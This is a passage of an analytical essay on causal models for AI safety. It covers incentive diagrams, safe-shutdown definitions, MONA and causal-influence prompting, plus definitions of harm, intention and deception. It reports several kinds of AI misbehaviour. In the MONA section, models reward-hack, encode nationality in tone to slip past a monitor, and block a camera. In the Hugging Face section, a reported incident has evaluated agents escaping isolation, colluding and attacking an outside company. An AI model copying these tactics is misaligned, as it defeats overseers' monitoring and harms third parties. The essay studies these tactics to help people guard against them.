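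Some invented numbers show what the definition measures. Suppose the system can show a calm feed or an angry one. A moderate user clicks on 30 of every 100 calm posts and 20 of every 100 angry posts. The angry feed makes her angry, and an angry user clicks on 50 of every 100 angry posts. The best policy is therefore to show the angry feed. To isolate the part of its success that comes through her opinions, we keep the angry posts but give her the opinions she would have had after the calm feed:

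$$E[U] = 50, \qquad E[U_{O_{\text{calm}}}] = 20$$

An instrumental control incentive exists when these two expectations differ under every optimal policy, for some alternative decision. Here the 30 extra clicks come entirely from changing her mind.

The diagram doesn't contain these numbers. If there is no path, no choice of functions can create the incentive. If there is a path, some choice of functions creates it, but the real functions may not. For example, if angry users clicked no more often than moderate ones, the diagram would be the same, but the system would have no incentive to make users angry. So if the diagram is right, the test can show that a design doesn't create the incentive, but it can't show more than that a design might.

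The differences between the four properties matter in practice. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their school and gender. Race influences which school they attended, and the school influences their grades. Race has no value of information, because knowing it wouldn't improve the predictions once the system knows the school. But every optimal policy still responds to race through the school. Hiding the school from the system removes that response but gives race value of information, so the system would use any new clue to an applicant's race. An engineer who checked for only one of these two properties would miss one of the two problems.

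### Cutting the path

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. In the invented example, the model predicts the clicks of a moderate user, so the calm feed gets a reward of 30 and the angry feed gets 20. The system now shows the calm feed because changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward. This only works if the model predicts what the user would click on with her original opinions. Engineers could, for instance, train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if nobody had seen the other posts.

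*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this remedy. It calls part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for that part and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical to rank them and train a system to promote the best ones. Another is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to manipulate. An engineer can train the agent to ignore whatever it gains through the delicate parts, instead of trying to write a better reward for them.

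The agent then maximises a path-specific effect, the part of its action's effect that doesn't travel through the delicate variable. To calculate it, we choose a default action and ask how much reward a different action would earn if the delicate variable behaved as it would have under the default:

$$\text{score}(d) = E[U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}]$$

Here d̄ is the default action. With the calm feed as the default, the scores are again 30 and 20. An engineer can estimate the default course of the user's opinions by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how opinions usually change, or holding them at their starting value, as in the frozen preference model.

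An agent trained this way can still react when a delicate variable changes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream. The short route is worth 10 and the long route is worth 1, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores each route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person has fallen in by accident, it takes the short route.

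The calculation has the cross-world problem described earlier. It combines the clicks on one feed with the opinions produced by another, and no user can both read a feed and keep the opinions she would have had without reading it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. Engineers can compute the effects in a simulator, or estimate them using assumptions they can't fully test. They also have to observe the delicate variable, which is difficult when it is a belief. Deciding which variables to protect is partly a moral question.

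This approach also assumes that the delicate variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Suppose even a moderate user clicks on 35 of every 100 angry posts. If the system scores feeds as though her opinions will stay moderate, the angry feed scores 35 and the calm one 30. The system therefore shows her the angry feed and radicalises her, even though it has no incentive to change her opinions.

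Farquhar and colleagues found this weakness in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations, which shows that removing the incentive doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift, so it can't show how stable real people's tastes are.

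### Defining a safe shutdown

A shutdown button raises a harder version of the problem, since people want the system to respond to the button without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, whose work forms a chapter of Carey's thesis, represent the situation as a chain:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

The system first acts (D₁), which may affect whether the human asks it to shut down (H). It then decides whether to comply (D₂), which affects whether it and any systems it created shut down (S), and so how well things go for the human (U). In the paper's example, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations might talk the user out of leaving, or open a new window when she tries to go.

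They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, shutdown happens.
- **Vigilance.** The system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she should expect to do worse by letting it continue.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would never leave the human below a neutral level of expected utility, which we set at zero.

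Without the last condition, a system could make itself indispensable, perhaps by taking over a hospital's power supply, so that even a vigilant person would not dare to switch it off.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the human does at least as well as the neutral level. When continuing looks worse than shutting down, she requests shutdown and the system obeys, so she gets what shutdown gives her. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good for her as shutting down. Averaging over both kinds of case gives:

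$$E[U] \geq E[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

where S = 0 means shutdown. The proof doesn't depend on how the system works inside or whether it maximises anything.

However, it assumes that much of the hard part of the problem is already solved. A vigilant person needs to recognise when a system's plans will harm her, and she may be unable to do this with a very capable system. She could satisfy the definition by always requesting shutdown, but the system would then be useless. Carey and Everitt also allow some manipulation if it comes with large enough benefits. A system could cure cancer while persuading people to give it more computing power, and still meet all three conditions.

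The definitions help explain why earlier proposals fail. One proposal compensates an agent for the reward it loses when someone shuts it down. This removes its incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but also leaves it with no incentive to maintain a shutdown mechanism that it would need only during a shutdown. A path-specific version, which ignores effects through the instruction, gives the agent an incentive to prepare for shutdown, but not to keep the human properly informed. A third proposal has the agent infer people's values from their behaviour, but the agent may ignore an instruction if its initial assumptions about those values are wrong. In 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that gave a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. They proposed a new one, but applying it requires good approximations of vigilance and caution, which depend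 on the human's values. Carey's thesis contains no experiments on AI systems.

### MONA and short-sighted training

The clearest application to trained systems is a method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a monitor early on in order to cheat later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. At step i, with state s, action a and a discount γ on later rewards, it maximises:

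$$r(s_i, a_i) + E\left[\sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA drops the sum. In its place, an overseer scores how useful the action seems for the future:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer thinks are worth taking. In the causal influence diagram for ordinary training, paths run from the present action through every later state to every later reward. MONA removes later rewards from the objective, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states. It still has one over the approval it gets now, so it might try to mislead the overseer about its present action.

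Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings designed to reward cheating. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

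In the second setting, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English rather than Welsh. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the stated nationality. The change greatly reduced the ordinary model's performance but did not affect the MONA model's. The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera to score twice. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block it, while the MONA agent did not.

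A variation on the loan experiment shows the importance of drawing the diagram correctly. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and reward hacking returned. Although the training was still short-sighted, there was now a causal path from the summary through the later decision to the approval score.

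It is less clear that causal diagrams led to the invention of MONA. Farquhar and colleagues explain the method in terms of short-sighted optimisation, then use a diagram to formalise why it works. The forerunners they list include approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, and a proposal from earlier incentive analyses that used causal diagrams. They also note that the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA. MONA therefore builds partly on earlier work with causal diagrams, but the paper is better evidence that a diagram can explain a safeguard than that drawing one helps engineers find it.

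MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test results. It rules out good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer doesn't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues think it is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones. Even for those, it removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

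### Putting the diagram in the prompt

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to draw a causal influence diagram of its task, with utility nodes for helpfulness and for risks such as a privacy violation. They then put a text version of the diagram in the model's prompt and let the model revise the diagram as it worked.

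They compared this with safety prompts that simply told models to consider risks and behave safely. For GPT-4o, the proportion of risky requests refused rose on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Risky cases | Refused with a safety prompt | Refused with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench (phone control) | 35 | about 26% | 80% |
| RedCode-Exec (running code) | 4,050 | 31% | 47% |
| AgentHarm (varied harmful tasks) | 176 | about 74% | 87% |

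On RedCode-Exec, harmful code still achieved its purpose in 42% of cases, down from 54%. Each action cost roughly three times as much as with the simpler prompts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also completed up to 14% fewer of the low-risk phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared partway through a task. On the phone benchmark, GPT-4o refused only 37% of risky requests when it had to keep its first diagram. Revision hardly changed the results for code, where the danger was usually visible from the start. Ten further phone tasks included malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts that the agent would read. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with a diagram and one without. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one with a diagram, and the attacks sometimes led it to add false nodes to the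 diagram.

These gains are useful, but they provide little evidence about incentive analysis. Nobody used the diagrams to work out what training had rewarded, or applied the graphical tests to them. The comparison prompts didn't require an equally detailed account of consequences without a diagram, so the improvement may have come from the extra thought. The AI models tested also date from 2024, and newer ones may already reason this way unprompted.

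### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised three objections to the programme in an online discussion. He warned that his thoughts were half-baked and that he didn't know all of the work well. He liked the idea of applying incentive analysis to deployed reinforcement learning systems, but doubted that it could be a central part of making them safe. A member of the working group largely accepted his points but remained more hopeful about the approach.

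Christiano expected most systems worth deploying to have problematic control incentives, so rejecting every system that had one would leave little to use. The group replied that nobody could remove them all. It hoped to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive to control them or why that was impossible. MONA is a partial success because it removes an agent's incentive to control later states but not its incentive to influence the overseer's approval. The group has defined success for shutdown but has no practical method of achieving it.

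He also thought that analysts would need to know exactly what a system's incentives were and how it responded to them, and that by then a general framework might add little. The working group agreed that it needed finer measures, such as whether a decision would push a variable in a particular direction. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their graphical results can't be used to compare the strength of incentives. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the framework to repeated decisions by agents with limited memory and attention, though mainly for economic modelling. But a more detailed model requires more facts about the particular system. In the loan experiment, anyone could have drawn a path from the summary to the later decision, but it took a training run to discover that the model would hide nationality in its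 tone.

His remaining objection was that the diagrams miss important incentives. Suppose one AI system predicts what will happen, and another chooses actions to get favourable predictions. The second system is rewarded when the prediction is made, so the diagram has no arrow from later events to that reward. Yet if training keeps the predictor accurate, the best way to get a favourable prediction is to choose an action that will actually change the world. Together, the two systems therefore have an incentive to manipulate the world.

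The working group hoped to capture such cases with diagrams of several agents, and was starting to study incentives to influence variables that don't lead to reward. Carey's thesis later defined "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether it serves the agent's goal or is only a side effect. That widens the range of dangers the analysis can find, but Christiano's example remains a practical warning. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has the same structure. If its engineers keep retraining the click model on users whom the angry feed has already changed, the model will learn that angry posts get 50 clicks, and the incentive will return through a process the original diagram left out.

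### Who draws the diagram?

All of these results depend on the analyst drawing the right arrows and correctly labelling what the agent chooses and wants. Everitt and colleagues answer that designers often know the arrows because they built the system. That is a good answer for what determines the reward, but a weaker one for the world outside the system or the goals a network learned in training.

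In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) concede that modellers often assume the causal diagram. They try to use experiments to determine it instead. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would behave differently once it could learn that its actions had different consequences. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

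In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Its chance of finding the cheese if it goes right is:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

Going left gives the mouse only a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. The experimenter has changed the mechanism that determines where the cheese is, and the mouse's decision rule has changed in response. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, enough experiments of this kind reveal which variables are decisions and which are the utilities those decisions are chosen to increase.

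By this definition, a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, because it can't adapt when the effects of its actions change. The policy together with its training process is an agent, since retraining after such a change would produce different behaviour. This definition is useful for analysing what training rewards, but less useful to someone who has only the finished model and wants to predict what it will pursue.

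*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on this work, identifies further problems. Kenton and colleagues do not specify which variables count as mechanisms, and the same model can be written with or without the mechanism variables. Their algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent agents' utilities, and it is a theoretical procedure that engineers cannot readily run. The experiments are most practical in software simulations, where they are cheap. For long-term risk, the hardest arrows to test are those from a system's actions to its overseers' ability to stop it.

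### A diagram of the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what incentive analysis could contribute. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

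The following diagram is an after-the-fact illustration and does not come from METR or OpenAI. Let A₁ be an agent's early actions, O the state of computers outside the evaluation, K what the agent knows about the scorer, A₂ the agent's later answers, S its score, and R the scoring rule.

$$A_1 \to O \to K \to A_2 \to S, \qquad R \to K, \qquad R \to S$$

If we treat the score as the agent's utility, the scoring rule has value of information, because an agent that knew the rule could choose answers that score better. Developers could have seen this beforehand without knowing anything about Hugging Face. If we also fix how the agent turns knowledge into answers, so that A₁ is the only decision left, the diagram has a path from the agent's early actions through outside computers to its score, so it admits an instrumental control incentive over those computers.

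But developers who trusted the isolation would have left out the arrow from A₁ to O, and the design would have passed the test. They would have drawn the arrow only if they already doubted the isolation, which would have been reason enough to strengthen it. The diagram also would not have shown how likely a break-in was, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate in one. Showing that cooperation would have required arrows between the agents, which the developers also believed they had ruled out.

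Treating the score as the agent's utility is a further assumption. An evaluation score isn't necessarily the reward used to train a model, and agents may care about it only because earlier training rewarded similar scores. METR's judgement about the agents' motive makes the assumption plausible in hindsight, but the diagram alone couldn't have justified it.

The most useful thing the developers could have learned was to ask whether the agents should be told the scoring rule. If the agents had known it from the start, they would have gained nothing by breaking into outside computers to discover it, though they might have tailored their answers to the scorer. The developers could have weighed that trade-off in advance and tested how agents behaved with and without knowing the rule, in a setting where no harm would result if isolation failed.

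## Do causal definitions of harm, intention and deception help?

To judge whether someone caused harm, deceived someone or intended an outcome, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened under different circumstances. An operation harms a patient only if she would have fared better without it. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money doesn't intend to destroy the car parked beside it, because he would have lit the fire even if the car hadn't been there. Researchers have therefore used structural causal models to define harm, deception and intention, hoping to turn them into properties that engineers can measure and train for.

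### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Suppose half of all patients with some disease survive without treatment. Drug A saves 10% of patients, who would otherwise have died, and kills nobody. Drug B saves 30% but kills 20%, who would otherwise have lived. For every hundred patients:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without the drug | 50 | 30 |
| Survive only with the drug | 10 | 30 |
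| Survive only without the drug | 0 | 20 |
| Die with or without the drug | 40 | 20 |
| **Total surviving with the drug** | 60 | 60 |
| **Total surviving without it** | 50 | 50 |

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a similar pair of treatments, each with an 80% recovery rate, and observe that doctors favour the one that never kills. They define the harm done by an action a, in context x and with outcome y, as:

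$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here ā is a default action used as the baseline, such as giving no treatment, and U measures how well things go for the person affected. The first factor is the probability that the default would have led to outcome y*, given what actually happened. The second is how much better off the person would then have been, or zero if she would have been worse off, so saving one patient can't cancel out killing another. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped.

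Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. All forty patients who die after taking drug A would have died anyway, so the drug harmed none of them. Of the forty who die after taking drug B, twenty would have lived. Drug A has an average harm of 0 and an average benefit of 0.1, while drug B has an average harm of 0.2 and an average benefit of 0.3. Benefit minus harm is 0.1 for both, which is the ten-point gain in survival. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that only maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two drugs.

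Their remedy is to subtract harm from the objective, with a weight λ:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

With λ = 1, drug A scores 0.6 and drug B scores 0.4.

Making an agent averse to risk doesn't have the same effect. In another example, Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to twenty, cancel the investment and return her $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by twenty. One that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because shrinking or cancelling the investment reduces the variance and the trade doesn't. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than she would have been if the assistant had left her investment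 alone.

### What a trial leaves open

As with the drug in the first section, a trial shows only the totals at the bottom of the table, not the sizes of the four groups above them. If the drug kills a share k of patients, it must save a share k + 0.1, and any k from 0 to 0.4 fits the results.

Further assumptions can narrow this range. If we assume that the drug never kills anyone, k is 0, which is right only for drug A. If we assume instead that a patient's outcome with the drug carries no information about her outcome without it, k is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is right only for drug B. We can't tell from the survival rates which assumption to make.

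Knowing why a drug kills is more useful. Suppose 40% of patients are allergic to drug B, and doctors can test for the allergy. A trial that separated the two groups might find that the drug cuts survival from 50% to zero among allergic patients and raises it from 50% to 100% among the others. The drug must then have killed every allergic patient who would have lived without it, or 20% of all patients, and nobody else. So researchers can sometimes settle a cross-world question if they know which variable to measure.

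When such knowledge is unavailable, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm that fits the data. This keeps an agent within its permitted ratio of harm to benefit. But here the largest value is 0.4 for both drugs, so the agent again could not choose between them.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome can lead an agent to do needless harm after some change in circumstances, even if engineers retrain the agent. Suppose doctors rate an agent's treatments and penalise deaths after drug B more heavily than deaths after drug A. This works as long as B is the drug that kills. If conditions change so that A kills and B doesn't, while the survival rates stay the same, the ratings still favour A.

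The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. If the survival rates are the same before and after the change, an agent with the proposed harm penalty would miss it too, unless the agent learned about the new mechanism in some other way.

Richens and colleagues tried their definition on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with 2% less expected improvement had 90% less calculated harm. If that is accurate, taking harm into account would reduce patients' improvement very little. But the harm figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials couldn't test. The study also didn't involve a learning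 agent.

### Compared with what?

The amount of harm depends on the default action. If the default is to give drug A as standard care, a doctor who gives no treatment harms the 10% of patients whom the drug would have saved. If the default is no treatment, the same doctor harms nobody.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to defining harm relative to a default action. The most obvious default for a doctor is to follow clinical guidelines, so a doctor who does this would do no harm even if the patient had a rare and terrible reaction to the recommended medicine. Beckers et al. prefer a default level of utility, below which a person can count as harmed. In their example, Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin normally has no reason to expect them, so he isn't harmed. If Robin is Batman's caddie and gets new clubs every season, the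 default is higher and he is harmed.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the action a doctor ought to take. Likewise, the effect of a treatment has no definite value until someone specifies the alternative. This is a good answer for investigators, who can report several comparisons after the event, but it helps less with a system that must act on a harm penalty, because its designers have to choose the default beforehand. That choice includes a judgement about what the system owes people, which can't be derived from a causal model.

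The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The manufacturer allows ten seconds for a driver to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into a safety fence, injuring him. If the only options are hitting the fence or hitting the vehicle, the manufacturer can say that the car prevented something worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have avoided both. Adding the alert as a third option changes the verdict. Beckers and colleagues argue that people can't debate the dispute properly until they make the causal structure explicit, though they don't claim to settle it.

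### Actual causation and its counterexamples

An action can plainly harm people who would have fared just as badly without it. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, moments before rebels would have killed everyone there. Comparing what happened to the refugees with what would have happened without the bomb therefore shows no harm.

Philosophers call this preemption, and theories of actual causation try to deal with it. Such theories concern which particular event caused another, as opposed to what tends to cause what. In a definition by Joseph Halpern, which Beckers and colleagues adopt, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if it meets three conditions:

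- **Both happened.** X was x and Y was y.
- **The outcome depends on the cause once we hold some facts fixed.** There are other variables W, with actual values w, such that Y would have been different if X had been x′ and W had stayed at w.
- **Nothing is superfluous.** No smaller part of the cause would do.

In the drone example, the rebels did not kill anyone. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her below the default utility and causes, in this sense, that outcome instead of a better one.

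Being free to choose which facts to hold fixed also leads to strange verdicts. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having caused the death and harmed the soldier, even though he couldn't have saved him.

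Richens and colleagues handle preemption by measuring harm along chosen causal paths, but their method has a similar problem. In one story, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The stories have the same causal model, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm should be measured in the first story and total harm in the second. Beckers and colleagues had already objected that choosing paths lets a modeller tailor the result.

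These counterexamples matter less if engineers want a measure for a particular purpose than a rule that a powerful system can apply everywhere. A hospital comparing drugs can define harm as deaths that would not have happened without treatment. A system told never to cause harm will meet cases that its designers didn't foresee, and a definition that fails in a story about sharpshooters may also fail in some of those cases.

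### Intention

Intention matters for long-term risk because a system may seek something dangerous as a means to a harmless end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent.

Suppose the man who burns down his garage values it at $5,000 and gets $20,000 from the insurance, for a gain of $15,000. If he were going to get the payment anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone and gain the full $20,000, so he intends to collect the insurance. He doesn't intend to destroy the car inside, because if something else were going to wreck it anyway, leaving the garage alone would still earn him nothing and he would still gain by burning it.

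Formally, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if there is a set of variables Y and a set of situations W for which:

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}]$$

The right-hand side is what the alternative would earn if, in the situations W, the variables Y took the values they would have had under the agent's own policy. The definition has three clauses:

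- **Y includes the outcome in question, and W includes the actual situation.** Y may include other variables as well, because people often act for several reasons. A donor might give to charity to help others, impress her friends and pay less tax, when no single reason would have been enough.
- **Some alternative satisfies the inequality.** Once its intended outcomes are guaranteed, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer what it did.
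- **No smaller Y or W would do.** This excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter. It also excludes luck. A recommender system doesn't intend the viewing time it gains when a user falls asleep with the app running.

Intention is defined using the agent's own model of the world. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

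Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They also show that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through the outcome to utility. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee therefore intends to stay on. However, the definition leaves out foreseen side effects, even nearly certain ones, which lawyers sometimes treat as indirectly intended. A system could cause a catastrophe that it fully expected without intending it, so a system with no harmful intentions could still be unsafe.

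We can rarely inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. The test matches the definition if the system always finds the best policy for its circumstances and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

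They applied the test to the language model GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but carried on if the user said "apple". In another case, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself, but recommended the aspirin once he added that an ambulance was on its way. According to the test, it had intended to get him to seek help.

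These were individual conversations chosen as demonstrations, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way. One of them also shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. A tester could check by adding a sentence that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not be the reason for the refusal.

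### Deception

Ward and three co-authors had already used a version of this idea to define deception in 2023. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise it, one agent deceives another about a proposition if:

- the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision;
- the second agent has a false belief about the proposition;
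- the first agent doesn't believe the proposition.

An agent believes a proposition, in this sense, if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.

In the example, a war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, and attacks if the defender retreats. The defender gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for holding its ground if strong or retreating if weak. An honest defender retreats when weak, is attacked and earns 1. A weak defender that holds its ground avoids attack and earns 2, so the defender's best policy is to hold its ground every time.

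A weak defender that holds its ground meets all three clauses. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would rather retreat, so it holds its ground to prevent an attack. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong, and would attack if it learned otherwise. The defender doesn't believe it is strong, because it would behave the same way whatever its strength.

That last step shows a weakness of inferring beliefs from behaviour. A salesman who sincerely thinks his product is safe, but would call it safe regardless, also fails to "believe" it in this sense. If he is wrong, he counts as deceiving his customers. Some people would accept that verdict, but it doesn't distinguish lying from indifference to the truth.

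Sahbane and colleagues trained simple agents on two games. In the war game, an agent without safeguards learned to deceive. They also tried path-specific training, which removes the agent's influence on the other player's decision, and shielding, which rejects any policy that meets the definition of deception. Both produced the best honest policy. In the second game, one player sees a number and signals it to another, who guesses it. The signaller usually gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. Shielding again produced the best honest policy. The path-specific agent learned nothing useful, because influencing the other player was its only way to earn anything.

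The second game shows an advantage of having a definition, since shielding blocked deception without blocking honest communication. But Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could solve these one-step games by hand. Their method requires a safe policy to start from and checks every possible situation, and nobody can enumerate every conversation a language model might have.

### From definitions to tests on large models

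Each of the three definitions requires information that is hard to get for a large network, so having a definition of deception isn't enough to tell whether such a network is deceiving anyone. Measuring harm requires a causal model of the people affected. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm also becomes intractable as causal models grow, although they expect the models people use to judge harm to be small. Testing for intention requires a way to guarantee one outcome without changing anything else the system responds to, which the test in the C-4 conversation failed to do.

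Training raises the same difficulty. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that engineers might try to make a language model more honest with human feedback or by training it on written principles. Researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention, so an experiment on "the effect of honesty" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what else about the model is allowed to change.

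Defenders answer that engineers can't train for or test a property that nobody has defined. Ward and colleagues cite a 2023 study of lying in language models that left intention out of its definition because the word had no clear meaning when applied to such models. Researchers still use the word in several technical senses. *Intention Collapse* (2026) applies it to the internal state from which a model produces its text, and reports only correlations between its measures of that state and the model's accuracy.

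The defenders' claim is too strong for training, since developers already train models to be harmless using people's ratings, with no formula for harm. The claim is more convincing for testing, because a definition specifies which comparison to make. For the agents that broke into Hugging Face, comparing runs where they are given the scoring rule with runs where they aren't would test intention in Ward and colleagues' sense. If giving them the rule stops the attacks, and giving them an equally long but irrelevant document doesn't, then they were probably attacking partly to learn the rule. The result would be less reliable for a system that could recognise the test, because it might stop attacking for that reason alone.

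## Must a capable agent learn a causal model of the world?

Incentive tests and definitions of harm both require someone to supply a causal model. If capable AI systems have to learn such models themselves, people might be able to extract one from a system instead of drawing it by hand. In *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment* (2022), Hobbhahn and Seiler argued that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, plausibly needs causal models of the world.

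One argument for learning a causal model is that it needs less data. Listing the probability of every combination of twenty yes-or-no variables takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers, but if the variables fall into four independent groups of five, 4 × (2⁵ − 1) = 124 numbers are enough. Causal models are also easier to update. When the climate warms, most of physics stays the same, so a system only has to relearn the parts that concern temperature. The argument about updating is more persuasive, because relearning one mechanism while keeping the rest depends on getting the arrows in the causal graph right. The saving in numbers comes from independence, and a graph with its arrows reversed can sometimes represent the same independence.

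Their other reason is that causal models help a system choose what to do. A system that knows only that people who take a drug tend to have milder disease may wrongly recommend the drug.

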